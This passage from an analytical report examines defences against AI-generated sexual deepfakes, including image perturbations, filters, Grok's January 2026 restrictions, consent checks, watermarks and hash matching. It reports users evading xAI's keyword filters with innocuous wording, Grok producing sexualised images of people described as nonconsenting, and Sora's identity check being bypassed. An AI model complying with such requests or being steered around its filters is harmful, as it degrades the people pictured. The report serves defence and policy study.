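The protection therefore works almost perfectly against one method but does almost nothing against the other. An attacker doesn't need to know which photographs are clean, because at ten seconds per image he can try all 50 in less than nine minutes.

| Share of photographs protected | Average number of clean ones | Chance of finding at least 1 | Chance of finding at least 20 |
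|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% | 94% |
| 90% | 5 | 99.5% | 1 in 42 million |
| 99% | 0.5 | 39% | Practically none |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 5% | Practically none |

To keep his chance below 50%, she would have to protect at least 98.7% of her photographs. If she has 50 photographs, that effectively means all of them.

The contrast is smaller if the abuser accepts a poorer likeness made from only four photographs, since he would find at least that many unprotected ones about 75% of the time. So protecting 90% of a collection was only a partial defence even against fine-tuning, though it would have forced many abusers to settle for worse fakes.

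Independence between photographs is the least realistic assumption, because a person with one unprotected photograph tends to have many. A woman who started using a protective tool this year may have ten years of earlier, unprotected photographs, which makes an abuser's chance of finding one 100%. Another may have had protection switched on when she opened her first account and have no unprotected photographs. Across a population, the outcome depends on how many people have no unprotected photographs.

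### Old photographs, other people's photographs and future models

A person can replace a photograph on her own profile with a protected version, but not the copies that other people have saved. Many pictures of her were never under her control. Friends post group photographs, schools and employers publish portraits, and local newspapers print pictures of sports days. A classmate can also take a new picture of her with his phone.

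The owner also has to choose a perturbation when she posts the photograph, while an abuser can wait for a model that didn't exist then. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) says that protected photographs often lose their protection when someone edits them with a model the perturbation wasn't made for, especially one with a different design.

Some protection carries over between models that share parts. Guo and colleagues computed their changes using the component that compresses pictures for the FLUX.2 editors. The same protected photographs also disrupted the largest FLUX.2 model, though the worst score fell from 0.463 to 0.386. IDProtector's protection probably carries over for a similar reason, because many generators use CLIP or ArcFace. But a developer who replaces a shared part can unintentionally leave millions of old photographs unprotected.

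### When the editor leaves the face alone

IDProtector and IDGuardian make a generator produce the wrong face, which helps when an abuser wants to show the victim in a new scene or pose. They do little against edits to clothing, because these mostly keep the face from the original photograph, so people who know the victim will still recognise her.

The two tools were tested on portrait generation, not undressing, so their similarity scores provide little evidence about nudification. Perturbations that disrupt the editor itself, such as TarPro's and SRIM's, are better suited to preventing it. But a failed edit may still do harm. Qu, Lu and colleagues (2024) warn in *ID-Guard* that a spoiled fake can leave the person recognisable and still stigmatise her. For many defences, a nude picture with a distorted background and a clear face would count as a technical success.

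Qu and colleagues designed ID-Guard to concentrate the damage to a fake image on the eyes, nose, mouth and eyebrows, and to make the face unrecognisable to software. They tested it on older face-altering programs, so it is unclear whether it would have any effect on an editor that changes only the clothes.

Researchers could run a more relevant experiment without nude images. They could ask volunteers for protected photographs, pass them through a real social network, and use current image editors to change the jacket each volunteer is wearing. The volunteers' friends could then say whether they recognised the person and whether the edit looked real.

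### The case for protecting photographs anyway

Defenders of these tools don't usually promise complete safety. Nasery and colleagues say that stopping a determined opponent is an open problem, and they aim to make abuse harder. This could deter a teenager acting on impulse, who may give up if the first result looks wrong.

Many teenagers would not bother to remove the protection themselves, but the developer of an undressing app can build the removal into the service, so that customers don't need to know a photograph was protected. The developer has to do this only once, while owners have to protect every new photograph. The argument that the work of removing protection deters misuse is stronger for general services, whose developers have no reason to help users get around it.

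Cameras or platforms could take over the work of protecting photographs. At the published speeds, one machine would need about 48 hours to protect a million photographs with IDProtector and about 13,000 hours with IDGuardian. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) describes a method that needs even less computing. It adds the same pattern to many photographs, which takes almost no computation and no GPU. The drawback is that anyone trying to defeat the protection has only one pattern to study.

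A platform could protect the photographs of a person that friends, schools and employers upload, as well as the person's own. It could also add the perturbation after its own compression, and separately for each size it displays, which would avoid some of the losses in protection that Sun and colleagues and Guo and colleagues measured. If platform protection raised the share of protected photographs from 90% to 99.9%, an abuser's chance of finding at least one unprotected photograph would fall from 99.5% to 5%. The platform could not recall copies people had already downloaded, and the 5% figure holds only if the protection never fails.

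Platforms might hesitate to add protective perturbations because users may dislike grain in their photographs. If a company offers image editing, as X does with Grok, the perturbation would also interfere with its own product unless it blocked only harmful edits. Protection built into cameras would cover pictures from the moment someone takes them, but it would spread only as fast as people replaced their phones.

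Companies that make avatars can protect a different group, their own customers. *IDDM* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an authorised personalization service should produce portraits that still look good but are harder for face-recognition systems to link to the customer. The customer keeps the original photographs private and can choose between more privacy and a closer likeness. This reduces the risk of tracking, but it doesn't stop someone who already has a real photograph of the customer from using it.

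Perturbations are most useful to people with few pictures online. With five photographs instead of 50, each with a 90% chance of perfect protection, the abuser's chance of finding an unprotected one is 41%. Parents who protect every picture of a young child from the start could do better still, because any they miss will resemble the child less each year. But a weak perturbation could be worse than none for people who trust it and may then post photographs they would otherwise have kept private. Sun and colleagues warn of such a false sense of security.

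## Safeguards inside generators and hosting services

A company that runs an image editor receives every photograph its users upload, including copies that the woman pictured does not control and so cannot alter. If a boy uploads a classmate's selfie and asks the editor to undress her, the company can stop him when the file arrives, when its software processes the request, while the model generates the picture, or just before delivery. It can also suspend his account afterwards.

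### Checks on the photograph and the request

A service can first compare an uploaded file's hash with those of known abuse images. xAI told Canadian investigators that it used NCMEC's list and others for Grok, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). This check can block known abuse images, but it won't flag an ordinary photo such as a classmate's selfie, because the photo isn't on the lists.

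The service then checks the request. Some of xAI's filters looked for keywords such as "child". The company said users got around its safeguards in late December 2025 by replacing obvious terms with innocuous ones. Keyword filters are weak against this because the meaning of a request depends on the photograph and the rest of the sentence. By June 2026, xAI was testing a system that takes this context into account.

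Researchers have published far more tests of missed abuse than of wrongly blocked requests. How much wrong blocking matters depends on who uses the service. Suppose a filter stops 95% of abusive requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others. The table applies this filter to 100,000 requests on each of two services. The first is a general editor, where we assume 1% of requests are abusive. For the second, we use 61%, which is the share of requests to Bouchaud and Semenzin's decoy that sought to undress or sexualise the person pictured.

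| Service | Abusive requests missed | Other requests blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| General editor | 50 | 1,980 | 68% |
| Editor with the decoy's visitors | 3,050 | 780 | 1% |

A company with millions of ordinary customers therefore has a commercial reason to loosen its filter, while the host of a site like the decoy has much less excuse.

### Refusal training and training data

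The model itself may still refuse a request that passes these checks. Developers train models to do this by showing them prohibited requests and rewarding a refusal or a harmless result. In the July 2026 audit of Hugging Face, two of the nine models refused a plain request to undress a woman.

Developers can also remove sexual pictures from the training data, so that the model learns less about drawing them. The best evidence that this works is still the fall in sexual variants of Stable Diffusion 2. Developers also have to remove abuse material. In 2023, the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B, a public list of billions of image links that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. Even without those images, a generator can learn nudity from pictures of adults and faces from pictures of children, then combine the two. A developer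 who wants to allow adult content would therefore have to keep pictures of children out of the training data.

Removing training data can make ordinary pictures worse, even though it doesn't block any requests. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024, users mocked its mangled pictures of people lying on grass. Many blamed the removal of nudity from the training data, though outsiders could not confirm the cause.

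### Checks on the finished picture

An output classifier checks the generated image before the service delivers it. Because it analyzes the image rather than the prompt, it may still catch abuse when a euphemism gets past the request check. If the request check misses 20% of abuse and the output check misses 10%, the two together miss 2% when their errors are unrelated, but 10% when the request check also misses everything the output check misses.

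Many apps have no working check of either kind. Daffalla and colleagues found in their test that 80% of face-swapping apps for iPhones accepted all four nude pictures, compared with 59% of Android apps. They suggest that store rules may explain the gap, since Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content and Apple has no specific rule of this kind. Some apps warned against explicit material but completed the swap anyway. Popular apps were no more likely to have a working filter, and the most popular one failed on the picture of a dark-skinned man.

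Fifty other apps let users put a face only into pictures the developer supplied. None of the pictures showed nudity, although 22 of the apps offered sexually suggestive ones. This limit stops users from supplying a nude body and needs no classifier, but it also prevents most of the harmless uses people want from a general editor.

Even a good classifier needs a definition of what to block. If it blocks only nudity, it lets through humiliating poses and bikini edits. Blocking swimwear too would stop people from editing their own holiday photographs, and would probably stop women more often, because nudity filters wrongly flag women more than men.

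### Accounts and abuse reports

A service that requires an account can limit the number of attempts and suspend people who keep making prohibited requests. In the sample of Grok requests that Fontana and colleagues studied, 839 users accounted for 1,526 confirmed cases, so 687 cases (45%) came after a user's first. If X had suspended each user immediately after the first case, and nobody had opened a new account, it would have prevented only those 687.

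Requiring payment lets a company attach a name to an account, but Henry Ajder, a deepfakes researcher, told Fortune that users can easily supply false details and temporary payment methods. Charging for a service also doesn't indicate that it is safe. Among face-swapping apps, 56% of those without a filter charged for the feature, compared with 30% of those that blocked every nude picture.

Companies can also sue users. Moon (2026) reported in July that xAI had sued a man over sexualised images of adults and children (*xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). Lawsuits may deter people who use their own names, but they start only after the images have been made.

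Abuse reports have the same disadvantage and cover only pictures that someone other than the maker has seen. By 6 March 2026, X had removed 126 posts containing NCII or CSAM after reports from users in Canada. xAI could not give the Privacy Commissioner of Canada a comparable figure for Grok's separate app and website because it had no reliable way to produce one.

### Tests of Grok's January restrictions

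xAI told the commissioner that it blocked Grok's public account from making sexual deepfakes of identifiable people on 8 January 2026. It said it extended the block to the private chatbot inside X, and to the separate app and website, on 14 January. The limit to paying subscribers was narrower at first. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January that people could still use the separate app without subscribing.

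AI Forensics had already measured the fall in the public account's images of people in minimal attire by 13 and 14 January. That was too early for X's announcement of 14 January to explain it, so the measures of 8 January probably caused the fall. The subscriber limit alone would reduce the number of images but not necessarily the share that were sexualised, which suggests that the new filter had some effect.

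Grok's app and website were much worse. AI Forensics reported that people could use them to make content showing full nudity and sexual acts, and on 19 January it was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors. Desmarais (2026) reports that the overwhelming majority of Grok content in a mid-January analysis showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of the people shown may have been invented, so this isn't a measure of NCII.

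The best test of private requests used real people who had agreed to take part. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters gave the chatbot a series of requests after X announced its restrictions. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They often told Grok that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results:

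| Dates in January 2026 | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27 to 28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

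The fall from 82% to 67% could be chance. The standard error of the difference between two shares is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

which is about 9 percentage points here. The 95% range therefore runs from a 3-point rise to a 32-point fall. It should really be wider, because some requests followed others in the same conversation. But no plausible correction would turn either result into a working safeguard.

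The reporters did not ask for full nudity, so their results don't show how often Grok would have produced it. Grok returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven of the cases where it failed to produce a sexualised image. In others it gave an error, did not respond or generated an image of a different person, so some of the apparent refusals may have been faults.

Other tests also found gaps. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that the changes stopped some obvious requests but users could still get round them. In the Netherlands, the online abuse centre Offlimits demonstrated in court on 9 March that Grok could still undress people. The Cyprus Mail (2026) reports that xAI had argued it could not stop all abuse and should not be punished for what malicious users do.

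The Amsterdam District Court ruled against xAI and X on 26 March. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, explains that the companies had failed to show that their safeguards worked. The court prohibited them from generating or distributing images that undress Dutch residents, even partially, without explicit consent. The penalty for disobeying is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. The ban on partial undressing covers edits that the EU's new prohibition may miss.

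X told the Canadian commissioner in March that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". It did not give the original number, so the claim does not show how many violations remained. xAI supplied no figures for the separate app. It later limited free users further and improved its detection of minors and of requests to change clothing, but in June the commissioner still found that the companies had not shown that the safeguards worked. The companies refused to suspend Grok's image generator in the meantime but agreed to annual outside audits.

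The companies had also failed to plan for mass abuse. In its privacy assessment, xAI rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk, and X did not update its assessment to cover the new image generator until March 2026, eight months after launch. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that the EU's duty to assess systemic risks should have helped prevent the scandal.

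According to the Canadian findings, the companies dated the "edit image" button to 23 or 24 December, several days earlier than press reports did. People therefore had the button for about a week before Musk's post, which makes it even more likely that publicity caused January's surge.

### Models that run without the developer's filters

Grok is a closed service, meaning that its developer, xAI, runs the model on its own servers. xAI can therefore use every safeguard, but they may still fail. If a developer releases a model's weights, users can choose which safeguards to keep.

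| Safeguard | Closed service | Public demo of an open model | Open model on a user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on uploads, requests and results | Company runs them | Present only if the demo's maker or the host adds them | User can delete them |
| Refusal training | Present unless the company leaves it out | Present if the model's developer included it | Present until someone retrains the model |
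| Removal of sexual training data | Limits what the model can draw | Limits what the model can draw | Add-on files can reverse much of the effect |
| Account limits and records | Company can use them | Host can use them | None |

### Automatic tests of hosted apps

AI Forensics announced a way to test public demos on 5 August 2026. Its prototype sends a photograph to an image-editing demo on Hugging Face and examines the result. Bouchaud and Faddoul combine two checks, which can be written as

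$$\cos\big(f(x),f(y)\big)\ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad s(y)\ge \sigma$$

Here $x$ is the test photograph, $y$ is the result, $f$ is a face encoder and $s$ scores sexual content. The demo fails the test only if the result is sexual and shows the person in $x$. A sexual picture of somebody else or a clothed picture of the person in $x$ would pass.

The prototype described by Bouchaud and Faddoul tests what a Hugging Face demo produces. This avoids a problem some people had raised, that the company could not moderate demos because they contain arbitrary code. Of the 55 most "trending" image-editing demos, 83% used Gradio, a common toolkit that usually lets other software send requests automatically. Bouchaud and Faddoul report that the prototype found several demos that could undress people in images.

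The cut-offs $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are arbitrary. The choice of $\tau$ should matter little for undressing edits, which leave the face almost unchanged, but it matters more when a generator puts the person in a new scene. Choosing $\sigma$ is harder because a sexual pose may involve no nudity. The system also misses demos that make fakes of celebrities without an uploaded photograph, unless someone adds a program that recognises celebrities.

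Bouchaud and Faddoul don't give an error rate, so it is unknown how many harmless demos the system would flag. A host would also have to repeat the tests, because a developer can change a demo later or learn to recognise the test picture. Varying the photographs would make the test harder to recognise and would reveal filters that fail only for people with dark skin. The original audit by Bouchaud and Semenzin did not cover private demos, but Hugging Face could presumably test those too.

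### Asking the person in the photograph

All of these checks are designed to detect prohibited pictures, but none can determine whether the person shown consented. X and xAI had no process for obtaining consent, and argued that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate. The Canadian commissioner accepted that checking consent might be impractical on a general social network, but found that if the companies couldn't do so, they still needed safeguards that prevented sexualised deepfakes.

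The best-known consent check was in Sora, a video app OpenAI launched in September 2025. Users who wanted the app to copy their likeness recorded a short video of themselves reading numbers aloud, which made it harder for someone else to use an old clip. They then chose who could use their likeness and could delete videos that included it. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, said it got past the identity check within a day with fakes of well-known people. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora.

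The loss of privacy depends on how a service matches faces. A one-to-one check compares a live recording with one photograph, and the company can delete both embeddings afterwards. A service that blocked uploaded photographs of anyone who objects would have to search a permanent register of faces. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons and the register held 10 million people, an unregistered person's photograph would match about ten of them by mistake.

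A register of this kind would also attract hackers and police, and people can't replace a stolen face as they can a password. For this reason, EU law treats biometric data used to identify someone as sensitive. One-to-one checks are safer, but they would prevent people from repairing photographs of dead relatives unless the service required the checks only for risky edits. The checks also can't detect when an abusive partner has forced someone to make the recording.

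### Metadata, watermarks and the EU marking duty

Content marking records that a picture came from AI. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard attaches a signed record of who made or changed a file and when. The signature covers a hash of the image data, so software can detect later changes, but a screenshot does not include the record. Google's SynthID puts an invisible watermark in the pixels, which a special detector can read. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) note in *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery* that such watermarks are meant to survive cropping and filters better than metadata does.

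Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form. The mark need not be visible to someone looking at an image. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains that the duty applied from 2 August 2026 to systems that went on the market from that date. Older systems had until 2 December. EBU Spotlight (2026) overlooks this later date when it describes all AI-made or modified content as subject to labelling since August.

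Marks could help an investigator trace a fake to the service that made it and make it easier for a victim to prove that it isn't real. They could also help analysts at hotlines such as the IWF separate more synthetic images from photographs of children who need to be found. But someone who runs an open model can often switch off its watermark, so a missing mark doesn't prove that a picture is genuine.

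Labeling a sexual deepfake but leaving it online does much less to prevent humiliation than to prevent deception. Qiwei and colleagues distinguish harm to viewers, who are deceived, from harm to the person shown, who loses control over her sexual image whether or not anyone believes it. Forums for sexual deepfakes already label them as fake. In a 2024 decision, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, found labels inappropriate for such images because the harm came from sharing and viewing them, not only from deception.

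Qiwei and colleagues argue that research on synthetic images neglects sexual abuse. Of 39 highly cited papers, 34 did not mention it, five mentioned it in passing, and none designed a defence against it. The result partly reflects how they searched, because terms such as "detection" and "watermark" would miss much of the work on protective perturbations. It is still good evidence about research on detecting and marking fakes.

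### Finding copies of known images

Victims can also ask platforms to block a particular picture. StopNCII, which a British helpline launched in 2021, is for adults. NCMEC's Take It Down, which is separate from the American law of the same name, has covered images of people under 18 since 2023. With both services, software on the victim's device computes a hash of the picture she selects, and only the hash leaves the device. Participating platforms then compare it with the hashes of pictures that users upload.

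For still images, StopNCII uses a perceptual hash called PDQ, which changes only slightly when someone compresses or resizes a picture. Each hash is a string of 256 ones and zeros, and software compares two pictures by counting the positions where their hashes differ. The hashes of unrelated pictures differ in about 128 positions, and a common rule counts 31 or fewer differences as a match.

A new fake of the same woman in another pose has a different hash, so a block on the first picture won't stop it. She has to submit each fake separately, and she can't create a hash of one she has heard about but never received. The system also doesn't reach websites that choose not to take part, which include many that specialise in sexual fakes.

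Hash matching is still useful when one picture is spreading through a school or workplace, because a single submission can stop copies on several large platforms without anyone at those platforms having to see the picture. Its main weakness is that the victim must discover the picture first. Shultz and colleagues criticise the EU's rules for placing the same burden on victims, and recommend that regulators act on their own initiative and measure success by how much abuse they prevent rather than how many images platforms remove.
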